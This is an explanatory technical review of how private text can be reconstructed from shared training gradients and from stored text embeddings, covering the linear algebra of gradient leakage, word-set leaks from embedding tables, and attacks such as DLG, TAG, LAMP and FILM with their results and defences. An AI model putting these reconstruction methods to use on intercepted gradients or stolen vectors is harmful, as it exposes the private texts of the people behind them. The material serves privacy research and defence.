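# Recovering text from gradients and from embeddings: why one leak reveals more than the other

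## The two leaks and what an attacker knows

Language models turn text into numbers, and two kinds of numbers computed from private text routinely end up on other people's machines. Organisations that train a model together often exchange gradients, which are lists of numbers that specify how each weight of the model should change to fit the texts it has just processed. Organisations that run a search service over their documents store a text embedding for each passage, which is a single fixed-length vector that represents the passage's meaning. Neither gradients nor embeddings look like text. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) wrote in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that people had long believed gradients were safe to share, and in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* Elaasar and Lopes (2026) describe the same belief about embeddings.

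Researchers have since recovered text from both. Gradient inversion reconstructs training texts from gradients, and embedding inversion reconstructs a text from its embedding. It is less settled whether gradients or embeddings reveal more, and why.

### One sentence inside a model

A tokeniser, a small program that comes with the model, cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the example sentence "Maria Keller starts chemotherapy at the clinic on Monday morning", we assume that each of the ten words is one token, though a real tokeniser might well split "chemotherapy". The model looks up each token in a table with one vector per vocabulary entry. This vector is the token embedding, and apart from a possible marker for the position, "Monday" gets the same one in every text.

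The ten vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step that mixes information between positions. After this step, the vector at the position of "Monday" also depends on other words in the sentence. In models that write text from left to right, those are only the words before "Monday". The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

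*EmbeddingGemma* (Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical encoder, meaning a model that outputs text embeddings. It has 308 million weights, 24 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers each, so the last layer yields 7,680 numbers for the ten-token sentence. The encoder averages the ten hidden states into one vector, a step known as mean pooling. It then applies two linear maps, the first up to 3,072 numbers and the second back down to 768, to produce the text embedding. A passage of several hundred tokens would also produce an embedding of 768 numbers. *Gemini Embedding* (2025) describes another Google encoder that averages in the same way, while some encoders take the hidden state of the first or last token instead.

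Papers use the term "token embeddings" for different things. Vera and colleagues use it for the final hidden states, while *DAGER* (2024), which presents an attack on gradients, uses it for the vectors that enter the first layer. The second, narrower use is safer, because a looked-up vector depends on one token and a hidden state can depend on the whole text.

For a search service the computation ends with the text embedding. Training goes further. The model makes a prediction from the sentence, such as the next token or a label, and a loss function compares the prediction with the right answer and returns a single number, ℓ. Software then works backwards through the layers and computes, for every weight, how much ℓ would change if that weight moved slightly. Together these derivatives form the parameter gradient:

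∇W = ∂ℓ(F(x, W), y) / ∂W

where F is the model, W its weights, x the text and y the right answer. A training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, W − η∇W, and η is the learning rate. If someone trains all the weights of a model with 308 million of them, the ten-word sentence produces a gradient of 308 million numbers. In practice the trainer usually processes a batch of B texts and averages their gradients, so that one list of numbers carries traces of all B texts at once.

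### Where each leak occurs

In federated learning, clients share gradients but keep their texts. A server sends the current model to its clients, each client trains it on its own texts, and the server combines the updates they return. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed this method for mobile phones, so that the data stay on the device. Hospitals, banks and law firms also have reason to keep their data local.

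What the client uploads depends on the protocol. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of gradient leakage, distinguishes two. Under FedSGD, the client puts all its data into one batch and uploads one gradient. Under FedAvg, it takes several training steps and uploads the changed model, so the server can recover only the accumulated change over all the steps. The distinction hardly matters for a single step, because an attacker who intercepts the updated weights can estimate the gradient from them if they know the learning rate (*Differential Privacy*, 2025).

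The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server, whose operator follows the protocol but studies the updates it receives. A malicious server also alters the model so that clients' updates expose more, though Du and colleagues consider this easy for clients to detect. Clients can attack too. Zhu and colleagues pointed out that when clients exchange gradients directly, without a central server, each sees its neighbours' gradients. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) concerns a client that sees only the combined update of many others, which amounts to attacking a much larger batch.

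*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the common way to store and use embeddings. Software splits documents into chunks, an encoder turns each chunk into a vector, and a vector database stores the vectors. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it too, finds the nearest stored vectors and gives the matching chunks to a language model to use in its answer. An outside company often hosts the database. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) considers the case where the data owner sends that company only the vectors and keeps the text. The host is then in much the same position as the curious server. Elaasar and Lopes say an attacker might also get vectors from caches, traffic between internal services or stolen storage.

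### Two meanings of "gradient access"

Much of the confusion about this subject comes from using "gradient" for two things. The first is the parameter gradient of the secret text, which an attacker may have. The victim computed it from that text, so it is evidence about the text. The second is the input gradient, which an attacker may be able to compute and use to search for the text. The attacker runs a guess through a copy of the model, measures how far the result is from the leaked numbers, and differentiates that distance with respect to the guess. The derivative shows how to change the guess to reduce the distance. Anyone with the weights can do this for any guess, and it adds no information about the secret beyond what the leaked numbers contain.

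Zhu and colleagues' attack uses both, which makes it a good place to see the difference. The attacker starts with random vectors x′ in place of the token embeddings and a random label y′, and computes the gradient ∇W′ that this dummy data would produce. The distance to the leaked gradient is

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

The attacker then computes ∂D/∂x′ and ∂D/∂y′, adjusts x′ and y′ to make D smaller, and repeats. The leak is ∇W. The derivatives of D are input gradients, which the attacker computes locally. Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *A Survey on Gradient Inversion*, count one forward pass and two backward passes per round, one for the weights and one for the dummy inputs.

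An attack on embeddings can use input gradients as well. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, searched for a text x̂ whose embedding Φ(x̂) is as close as possible to the leaked Φ(x*), by minimising ‖Φ(x̂) − Φ(x*)‖². Because words are discrete and gradient descent needs continuous variables, the attack puts a weighted mixture of all the word vectors in the vocabulary at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. This requires full access to the encoder, but the only evidence about the secret text is its embedding, and the attack never uses a parameter gradient computed on that text.

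Morris and colleagues use "gradient" in both senses within one paper. Their method, Vec2Text, repeatedly corrects a guess by embedding it again. When they introduce it, they note that the attacker can query the encoder but "cannot compute its gradients", meaning input gradients. When they later compare their work with federated learning, they mean parameter gradients. An attack can also use parameter gradients without input gradients. The *DAGER* attack starts from a leaked parameter gradient and tests candidate tokens against it using only forward passes.

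| Attack | What leaked | Input gradients used in the search? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Parameter gradient | Yes |
| *DAGER* | Parameter gradient | No |
| Song and Raghunathan, with full access | Text embedding | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | Text embedding | No |

If an attacker who has stolen an embedding later obtains the encoder's weights, searching for the original text may become easier, but the evidence is still the same 768 numbers.

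### Three questions to ask of any attack

Results in this field are hard to compare without knowing what leaked, what the attacker knows about the model, and what other data or assumptions the attack relies on.

Two leaks of the same type can give an attacker different information. A gradient may cover every layer or just one. It may come from a single text or be an average over a hundred, and the client may have added noise before sending it. With embeddings, it matters whether the attacker has one vector per text or one per token.

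Miranda, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models*, distinguish white-box access to a model, where the attacker has the weights and architecture, from black-box access, where the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access, with a partial view of the internals, lies in between. In federated learning, the server has white-box access because it distributes the model. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) accordingly assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. Someone who steals a vector database often has less access to the model. Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker who can call a commercial encoder over the internet but cannot see its internals. This attacker must still know which encoder to call. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) treats that as a strong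 assumption and tries to identify the encoder behind a search system from the outside.

The easiest question to overlook is what other data the attacker has. Du and colleagues rank the assumptions of gradient attacks by how easily a real attacker could meet them. The attacker already has the gradient, the model, and the number and size of the inputs, and can learn general regularities of the data almost as easily. It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows how the client's own data are distributed, or the client's learning rate and batch sizes, because clients have no duty to disclose them. Attackers on embeddings mostly need example pairs of texts and their vectors, which they can make cheaply if they have query access. Morris and colleagues estimate that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at 2023 prices.

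Such extra knowledge affects how to interpret a result. An attacker who has recovered "Maria Keller starts chemotherapy at the clinic on" and asks a language model for a likely ending may well get "Monday morning". Those two words would count as recovered, although they did not come from the leak.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

Suppose an attack returns "Maria Keller starts treatment at the clinic on Tuesday morning". Two of the ten words are wrong. Exact match, the share of texts recovered without any error, counts this one as a failure. (Definitions differ slightly: Elaasar and Lopes ignore capital letters and surrounding spaces.)

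The other text scores give partial credit. Token F1 compares the tokens in the guess with those in the original, ignoring order. It combines the share of the guess that is right with the share of the original that was found. Both are 8 out of 10, so token F1 is 80 on a scale of 100. ROUGE-1 does the same with single words, counting repetitions, and also gives 80. ROUGE-2 uses pairs of neighbouring words. There are nine pairs, and each wrong word is in mid-sentence and so belongs to two of them, which leaves 5 out of 9 correct, or 56. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. That sequence has eight words, so the score is again 80.

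BLEU looks at sequences of one to four words and takes the geometric mean of the shares that match, with a penalty for guesses that are too short. The shares here are 8/10, 5/9, 3/8 and 1/7, and BLEU comes to 39. The placing of the errors matters a good deal. "Anna Weber starts chemotherapy at the clinic on Monday morning" also has two wrong words, but they stand together at the edge and break fewer sequences:

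| Guess | Exact match | Token F1 and ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong treatment and day | No | 80 | 56 | 39 |
| Wrong name | No | 80 | 78 | 76 |

The guess that fails to identify the patient has the much higher BLEU. None of these scores measures harm to privacy. A scrambled list of all ten words would get a perfect token F1.

Cosine similarity compares the direction of the guess's embedding with that of the original's, and equals 1 when the directions are the same. All the text scores require the original text, so only the experimenter can compute them. But an attacker with the leaked vector and query access can compute the cosine of every guess and use it to guide the search. Morris and colleagues assume that a cosine of exactly 1 means the attacker has found the text, because different texts rarely have the same embedding. A guess that scores just below 1 can still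 contain errors. In one of their examples, a guess about a German painter already scores 0.99 with the wrong birthday and birthplace.

### The claim of 2023

Morris and colleagues compared the two leaks in their paper's related-work section. They likened vector databases, which hold embeddings, to federated learning, in which participants share gradients, and cited Zhu and colleagues for recovering text from a language model's gradients. They wrote that such techniques do not carry over to embeddings because "the gradient of the model is relatively high-resolution", and they called their own task, recovering a full text from a single dense vector, "the more difficult problem".

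It was a passing remark, with no experiment behind it and no definition of resolution. If resolution means the number of numbers, the claim is true, because the gradient of the model above has 308 million and the embedding has 768. But the count proves little, since even the embedding has room for a short sentence. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take about 156 bits, and 768 numbers stored at 16 bits each take up 12,288 bits. The count doesn't show whether the numbers distinguish the sentence from all others, or whether anyone can find it in a reasonable time.

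The comparison also changes both the leak and the attacker's access to the model. The server in federated learning has the richer leak and the model's weights, while the attacker that Morris and colleagues assumed has one vector and can only send queries. If gradient inversion turns out to be easier, either difference may be the reason. Testing the claim requires attacks that change only one of them, using gradients blurred by noise and large batches, or embeddings held by an attacker who has the encoder's weights.

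## How the gradient of one layer contains its input

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix. Each attention step contains several, including the query matrix, and a text classifier usually ends in one. The gradient of a linear layer is a product of the layer's input and the error passed back from the loss. An attacker who has the gradient of a single layer can therefore often recover that layer's input with a little algebra, without searching or guessing.

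### One input and one division

A linear layer turns an input row x into an output row y = xW + b, where W is the weight matrix and b, the bias, is a row of numbers that the layer adds to its output. For the j-th output this means

y_j = Σ_i x_i W_ij + b_j

The weight W_ij occurs only in y_j, where it multiplies x_i. If W_ij grows by a small amount δ, then y_j grows by x_i δ, and the loss changes by x_i δ times ∂ℓ/∂y_j. Call this last derivative the error e_j. Then

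∂ℓ/∂W_ij = x_i e_j and ∂ℓ/∂b_j = e_j

or, for the whole layer at once, ∇W = xᵀe and ∇b = e.

A layer with two inputs and three outputs might have the input (2, −1) and the error (0.5, −1, 0). Its weight gradient then has the rows (1, −2, 0) and (−0.5, 1, 0), and its bias gradient equals the error. Each column of the weight gradient is the input multiplied by one entry of the error. Dividing the first column, (1, −0.5), by the first bias entry, 0.5, returns (2, −1). The second column gives the same answer, while the third contains only zeros and can't be used. An attacker can therefore recover the input without knowing W, as long as at least one entry of the error is non-zero.

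Zhang and colleagues credit the discovery to Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) generalised it in *Inverting Gradients*, proving that the gradient reveals the input of any fully connected (linear) layer, whatever comes before or after it in the network, as long as at least one error is non-zero. In a network made only of such layers, the attacker can start at the last one and divide all the way back to the original data. A transformer has attention between its linear layers, so each division yields only that layer's input. Many recent language models also leave out the biases. The columns are then still multiples of x, but the attacker doesn't know the scaling factors and recovers only the input's direction, without its length or sign.

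The condition about non-zero errors matters most when a model has learned an example perfectly. Its output error is then zero, which makes the error at every layer zero too. Geiping and colleagues point out that all such examples produce the same gradient and so can't be told apart, though they also say that exact zeros are rare in practice. A small error does not protect the text in the same way. If every error in the example above were a thousand times smaller, the gradient would shrink by the same factor and the quotient would still be (2, −1). Rounding or added noise would interfere with recovery only if it were large compared with these smaller numbers. Embeddings have no such exception, since an encoder outputs a vector for every text, however well it has learned that text.

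### Many tokens at once

A language model applies the same linear layer at every position. Ten tokens mean ten inputs and ten errors, and the gradient adds up their products. With the inputs stacked as the rows of a matrix X and the errors as the rows of a matrix E, the layer computes Y = XW + b and the gradient is

∇W = x₁ᵀe₁ + x₂ᵀe₂ + … + x_Tᵀe_T = XᵀE

Here T is the total number of tokens in the batch, across all its texts. Averaging over the texts only rescales E. *SPEAR* (2024), an attack on batches of images, gives this factorisation as a theorem. *DAGER* applied it to the attention matrices of language models, and the attack in *TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) also starts from it.

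To see what the sum does to the division, add a second token to the example, with input (1, 3) and error (0.5, 1, −1):

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column of the weight gradient | (1.5, 1) | (−1, 4) | (−1, −3) |
| Entry of the bias gradient | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Quotient | (1.5, 1) | undefined | (1, 3) |

The first quotient is the average of the two inputs. At the second output the errors sum to zero, so division is impossible. The third quotient is the second input, because the first input has no error at that output. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that, on a batch, division returns a mixture of the inputs, each weighted by its share of the total error at that output.

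Columns like the third are common in networks that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Wherever ReLU does this, the error is also zero, which happens for about half the entries in an untrained network. *SPEAR* uses these zeros to separate the inputs. It recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with batch size. Kalikman and colleagues note that the reliance on ReLU limits its direct use on standard transformers. In these models, no ReLU follows the query matrix.

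Even without ReLU, the gradient retains information about the mixed inputs. Every column of XᵀE is a weighted sum of the T input vectors, so all the columns lie in the subspace that those vectors span. The rank of the gradient, which is the number of linearly independent columns, is therefore at most T. The smallest version of GPT-2, an older language model that many of these attacks target, uses vectors of 768 numbers, so a batch of 32 tokens confines the columns of a query matrix's gradient to at most 32 of 768 dimensions. If the input vectors are linearly independent and the error vectors are too, the columns span exactly the same subspace as the inputs.

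The attacker then knows the subspace but not which vectors in it are the inputs. *SPEAR* shows that the only missing piece is an invertible T × T matrix, which for 32 tokens means 1,024 unknown numbers. For text, the attacker can instead use the span check that *DAGER* introduced to test candidate inputs one by one, because the first layer's inputs come from a known, finite table. Large batches weaken any method of this kind. At 768 tokens, or 24 texts of 32 tokens each, the columns can fill the whole space, in which case every candidate passes the check.

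### The embedding table and the set of words

Looking up a token embedding is also a matrix multiplication. The token "Monday" can be represented as a row with a 1 in its own place and zeros everywhere else, and multiplying this row by the embedding table gives the vector for "Monday". The formula ∇W = XᵀE therefore applies to the table too. Each token's row in the gradient is the sum of the errors at the positions where that token occurs, or zero if it does not occur.

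For the sentence about Maria Keller, ten of the table's rows would be non-zero, and the attacker could read off "Maria", "Keller", "chemotherapy" and the other seven words, though not their order. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) described this leak and used it to test whether a particular review was in another participant's training data. The attacker collects the words revealed by each batch and answers yes if some batch contains every word of the review. On reviews of doctors, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the test never missed a review that was there. Larger batches caused more false alarms because they contain more words. With 32 reviews per batch, 92% of the positive answers were right, but with 512 only 62% were.

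The words can be sensitive on their own. In another experiment, Melis and colleagues used them to infer the specialty of the doctor being reviewed, almost without error. Words such as "pregnancy" and "ultrasound" indicated obstetricians, while "depression" and "sessions" indicated psychiatrists.

Even without their order, the words of a single short text give away most of its information. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, but the order accounts for only 22 of the 156 bits needed to specify the whole sentence, and grammar rules out most of the possible orders. Zhu and colleagues call this leak "shallow" because the unordered words leave the sentence ambiguous, which seems too dismissive for a single short text. The description fits large batches better, because the attacker must also work out which word belongs to which text.

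*Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models* (Gupta, Gao and colleagues, 2022) also recovers the length of the longest text in the batch. GPT-2 has a second table with one vector per position, and the number of non-zero rows in that table's gradient gives this length. How often each word occurs is harder to determine, although the size of the word's gradient row gives a hint.

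GPT-2 uses the same table to look up tokens and to score candidates for the next one. Scoring gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and so some gradient. No row of the table's gradient is then exactly zero, and the attacker has to look for rows that stand out. If the client freezes the table, leaving it out of training and sending no gradient for it, this leak disappears, but the other linear layers still leak their inputs.

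### The classification head and the pooled vector

A text classifier often consists of an encoder, which pools its hidden states into one vector p, and a linear layer called the head, which turns p into a score for each class. For a single text, the head has only one input row, so its weight gradient is pᵀe, where e is its bias gradient. Dividing a column of the weight gradient by the matching nonzero entry of e gives exactly p, which is an embedding of the text.

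So an attacker with this gradient can use any attack that works on the stolen vector, and also has the rest of the gradient. Geiping and colleagues reached the same conclusion for image classifiers, calling reconstruction from the gradient "strictly easier" than reconstruction from the last layer's input. For text, this supports the 2023 claim only when the gradient comes from one text and includes the head, and both leaks come from the same model. It doesn't show how a gradient from one model compares with an embedding from another, such as a commercial search encoder.

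An experiment with images suggests that the representation may be most of what an attacker needs. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Defense against Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning from Representation Perspective*, ran Zhu and colleagues' attack on small colour photographs using different parts of the gradient. The attack failed with only the gradients of the convolutional layers, which come before the linear layers in an image model. The recovered pictures looked as good with only the representations computed from the linear layers' gradients as they did with the whole gradient. This result may not carry over to text, where a pooled vector represents a whole sequence of words.

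The head's gradient also depends on the label, which the attacker may not know. For one text, the attacker doesn't need the label, because the division cancels the error. The bias gradient also reveals the label. Classifiers usually convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and with the standard loss (cross-entropy) the error is the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted at the correct class. If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.7, the error is −0.3 for that class and 0.3 for the other. The bias gradient equals this error, so its negative entry identifies the label.

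For a batch of texts, the gradient of a head with C classes has a rank of at most C − 1, no matter how many texts are in the batch, because each text's errors add up to zero across the classes. If the head only separates positive from negative reviews, the rank is at most one. The gradient from eight reviews then contains a single weighted mixture of their eight pooled vectors, which can't be separated using the head's gradient alone.

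More classes help the attacker if each text in the batch has a different label. A text usually has its largest error at its own class, so that class's column consists mostly of that text's vector. *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) uses division in this way to reconstruct images from batches, approximating the bias gradient. Sun and colleagues found that the representations they inferred for each class had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true ones when each client had pictures from only two of ten classes, but 0.18 to 0.48 when each client had pictures from all ten.

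Li, Liu and Lei (2023), in *Beyond Gradient and Priors in Privacy Attacks*, tried to recover the vectors of a whole batch of texts. They attacked BERT, an encoder with an extra linear layer, the pooler, between its last hidden states and the head. Their method recovers the direction of each vector that enters the pooler and uses it as an additional target in a search for the text. With one text per batch, the recovered directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the true ones. With two or four texts, they were less accurate. The result for one text is less impressive than it looks because BERT's pooler has a bias, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient would return the vector exactly.

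For larger batches, the method does improve recovery, but it needs a pooler about 40 times as wide as the original, with random weights in the new part, so the server has to change the model before sending it out. With BERT's original activation function (the non-linear step after the pooler), the extra target improved ROUGE-1 over the best earlier attack by only 0.3 to 3.1 points on average across three datasets. The larger gains, up to 11.4 points, required a different activation function. The experimenters also used the true vectors to put the recovered ones in order, whereas a real attacker would have to try the possible orders. Li and colleagues argue that random initial weights are normal in training and need not arouse suspicion. Even so, an honest-but-curious server could not change the model this way unless the client had agreed to such a model from the start.

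### Why capacity does not explain the difference

The gradient of one GPT-2 query matrix has 768 × 768 = 589,824 entries, while a text embedding of the same width has 768. These counts exaggerate the advantage of gradients, because the gradient's entries are not independent. It takes only 48,128 numbers to fully specify a matrix of this size with rank 32. That is still 63 times as many as in the embedding, and the query matrix is only one of many in the model.

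But a short text, like the ten-word sentence, needs very little room. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, 32 tokens take about 500 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 24,576. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, express this as an upper limit on the number of tokens L that one vector can hold:

L ≤ (dimensions × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

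For the embedding above the limit is about 1,570 tokens.

Such a limit could be purely theoretical, since the last bits of a 32-bit number are of little use if they don't affect any model's output. Kuratov and colleagues therefore tested how much text a model can reproduce from one vector. They kept a language model fixed and, for each text, adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced the text with at least 99% of the tokens correct. Pythia-160M, a small model whose vectors also have 768 numbers, reproduced 80 tokens of book text. Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model with wider vectors, reproduced 1,568. A language model can predict part of a book from the preceding words, so they repeated the test with random words. Pythia-160M still reproduced 65 tokens, about twice the 32 in the example.

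These vectors were made so that the text could be recovered from them, whereas a search encoder is trained to put texts with similar meanings close together. That training doesn't particularly require an embedding to record whether an appointment was on Monday or Tuesday. The experiment shows that 768 numbers can hold a short text, so lack of space cannot be what makes embeddings harder to invert. It doesn't show whether an ordinary embedding uses that capacity.

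The way each leak combines the tokens better explains the difference. Mean pooling averages the token vectors into one, (x₁ + … + x_T)/T. The gradient multiplies each vector by its own error row before summing, which gives x₁ᵀe₁ + … + x_Tᵀe_T. Because the error rows usually differ, this sum can keep as many separate directions as there are tokens. If all the tokens had the same error row e, the gradient would be (x₁ + … + x_T)ᵀe, and the attacker would learn no more about the inputs than their sum, as with pooling.

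The gradient also has a part for every trained layer, including the first, whose inputs are token embeddings that attention has not yet mixed. An attacker can use linear algebra to look for individual tokens in that part. A text embedding is the model's output after many layers of mixing. Even if only one text matches the embedding, the attacker can't recover it by solving a linear equation.

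## Guessing text until its gradient matches: DLG, TAG, LAMP and FILM

Most attacks on text between 2019 and 2023 made little use of this linear algebra. They guessed a text, computed its gradient, compared it with the leaked gradient and improved the guess. Exact methods have since replaced these attacks, but the failures of the older attacks matter for the comparison with embeddings, because attackers often recovered very little even though they had the model's weights and usually its whole gradient.

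### Deep Leakage from Gradients, 2019

The first of these attacks was DLG, in which Zhu and colleagues adjust a dummy input and label to minimise ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the leaked one. The true text and label bring this distance to zero, and a wrong text will hardly ever do so by chance, so an attacker would recognise the right answer but the difficulty is finding it. Each step differentiates this distance, which already depends on a gradient, so the model has to be twice differentiable. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the ReLU functions in their image model with a smooth alternative.

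The method worked well on images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, its mean squared error was below 0.03 on four datasets, from handwritten digits to faces, while an earlier method had errors above 0.2. Batches took longer than single images. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the search lacked a clear direction because N images can be arranged in N! orders that all give the same gradient. Updating one image at a time helped.

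For text, Zhu and colleagues attacked a BERT model with random weights as it learned to fill in masked words. The search adjusted one continuous vector per position, and at the end the attacker replaced each vector with the nearest token embedding. They showed results for three sentences from a conference website. After 20 rounds, one ended in "child care will be glare". After 30 rounds, the whole text was right except for capital letters. They gave no scores for text, so these three sentences were the only evidence on text in the paper that the 2023 claim cited.

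DLG also had to search for the label, but did not find it reliably. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) reads the label directly from the gradient, so the attacker only has to search for x′. This helps less with a two-class text classifier, where an attacker could try both labels.

### Why words are harder than pixels

A picture looks much the same if every pixel is slightly off, but a recovered token is either right or wrong. Suppose the search for the sentence about Maria Keller puts the ninth vector a little closer to "Tuesday" than to "Monday". The gradients may match quite well, but the final lookup still returns the wrong day. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2021) add in *TAG* that a token has more possible values than a pixel, and that the sensitive part of a text is often a single name, time or place, which the attack has to get exactly right.

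Gradient descent also has trouble with word order. To swap "Maria" and "Keller", it must move both vectors gradually through regions that don't correspond to any word, and the distance may well rise on the way. The search can therefore get stuck on a guess that has the right words in the wrong places.

Deng and colleagues changed how the attack measures distance. In pretrained models, and in those with normally distributed random weights, most gradient entries are close to zero and a few are large. With squared differences, an entry that is off by 1 counts 10,000 times as much as one that is off by 0.01, so a few large entries dominate the early search. TAG adds the sum of absolute differences (the L1 norm), in which the ratio is only 100:

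D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖₂ + α‖∇W′ − ∇W‖₁

The factor α is larger for the early layers, because they are closest to the input.

The main test was CoLA, a collection of short sentences from linguistics publications, which a classifier learns to mark as grammatical or not. TAG recovered up to 88.9% of a sentence's tokens. It found 1.5 times as many tokens as DLG and scored 2.5 times as high on ROUGE-2. Deng and colleagues also found more leakage from models with smaller vocabularies and from shorter inputs.

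TAG improved word order much less than it improved word recovery. When other researchers ran both attacks on a pretrained BERT with 100 CoLA sentences, TAG had a ROUGE-1 of 78.9 and a ROUGE-2 of 10.2, against 59.3 and 7.7 for DLG. TAG recovered most of the words but few of the adjacent word pairs. From the film review sentence "i also believe that resident evil is not it", it recovered "believe", "resident", "evil", "is" and "i", scattered among wrong words such as "pack" and "down".

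### LAMP adds a language model

Those tests come from *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022), which deals with word order directly. Its attack alternates between two kinds of steps. The continuous steps adjust the vectors by gradient descent, as before, with a penalty that keeps their average length close to that of real token embeddings. Without the penalty, the vectors tended to keep growing.

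In the discrete steps, the attack rearranges the guess. It swaps two tokens, moves one token or a run of tokens elsewhere, or moves the beginning to the end. It keeps a new version if this lowers

gradient distance + length penalty + α × perplexity

where perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to GPT-2. "Nice weather is" and "weather is nice" may produce similar gradients, but GPT-2 finds the second much more likely. On BERT, each round had 75 continuous steps followed by 200 attempted rearrangements. Balunović and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the label and the length of the text, since one could otherwise try all the possibilities.

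On the same 100 CoLA sentences LAMP reached a ROUGE-1 of 89.6 and a ROUGE-2 of 51.9, five times TAG's. They then removed one component at a time:

| Version of LAMP | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 89.6 | 51.9 |
| No length penalty | 84.5 | 38.0 |
| No rearranging | 86.6 | 29.6 |
| Rearranging only at the end | 87.4 | 28.6 |
| Rearranging without the language model | 86.7 | 26.6 |

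ROUGE-1 hardly changes, so the words come mostly from matching the gradient, but their order depends heavily on GPT-2. Rearranging the words by gradient distance alone worked no better than leaving them in place, even though the correct order would have brought the distance to zero. The distance is apparently a poor guide to word order while some of the words are still wrong. Part of LAMP's success therefore comes from GPT-2's knowledge of English rather than the leaked gradient. That knowledge helps with ordinary sentences, but probably less with a list of names or account numbers.

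Longer texts and larger batches remained difficult. LAMP's ROUGE-2 was 16.3 on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, which are typically 14 to 27 words long. With four CoLA sentences per batch, the better of its two versions had a ROUGE-1 of 66.2 and a ROUGE-2 of 21.8. Under FedAvg, four small training steps with one sentence each gave nearly the same result as one batch of four.

### FILM starts from the words

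Gupta and colleagues abandoned gradient matching in their attack, FILM, also from 2022. It targets GPT-2 while the model learns to predict the next word of Wikipedia articles or of emails from the energy company Enron. FILM recovers the set of words in the batch from the gradient of the embedding table and then arranges them into sentences.

It does this with a beam search, which builds a sentence from left to right. At each step the search extends a fixed number of partial sentences with the words from the set that GPT-2 considers most likely, and keeps the best results. Keeping about 32 candidates gave the best balance of quality and cost. Because the set doesn't include word counts, the search penalises repeated word pairs. FILM then rearranges phrases and single words to lower the score

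S(x) = perplexity(x) + β‖∇ℓ(x)‖

The second term is the size of the gradient that the candidate would produce, not a comparison with the leaked gradient. Once FILM has the set of words, it relies on the language model to order them.

In the main experiments, this model, GPT-2, had already trained for up to 90,000 steps on the collection of sentences that the attacker wanted to recover, and it had memorised some of them. In one test, this training raised the average ROUGE-L by almost 30%. An attacker may gain this advantage by watching a long training run, but not by intercepting the first gradient.

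Recovery was close to perfect for single sentences, and FILM still produced long correct passages from batches of 128. But Gupta and colleagues aimed to recover at least one sentence per batch, not all of them. When they repeated the search 100 times on batches of 16, they found a partial match (a ROUGE-L above 25) for 34% of the sentences. Only 7% of the 100 outputs were that good, and the attacker would still have to pick them out. Fluency doesn't help with this, because a fluent output can have the facts wrong. For example, a sentence about a man who died in a plane crash on the way to Bangui in 1959 was reconstructed with Guadalcanal as the destination and 2015 as the year.

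FILM fails if the client freezes the embedding table. This defence barely raised a pretrained GPT-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text, from 11.40 to 11.48.

### Training a network to read gradients

An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of any text, and so can make as many text-gradient pairs as they like. *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) trained a small neural network on such pairs to predict the text from the gradient. The network outputs a probability for every vocabulary entry at every position, so it doesn't have to convert continuous vectors into tokens.

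A BERT gradient is too large an input for such a network. Even with the embedding table frozen, it has about 86 million entries. Wu and colleagues therefore assigned each entry at random to one of a much smaller number of bins and added up the entries in each bin. This left 1% as many numbers for BERT and 10% for a small three-layer language model. They tested both on 1,000 texts, one per gradient:

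| Target and attack | Tokens correct at their position (%) | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier, CoLA: TAG | 8.4 | 51.2 | 6.9 |
| BERT classifier, CoLA: trained network | 61.9 | 65.2 | 44.5 |
| Small language model, WikiText: TAG | 74.1 | 71.9 | 50.6 |
| Small language model, WikiText: trained network | 89.6 | 86.9 | 80.7 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the language model was easier to attack because its training labels are the text itself, while the classifier has one label per sentence.

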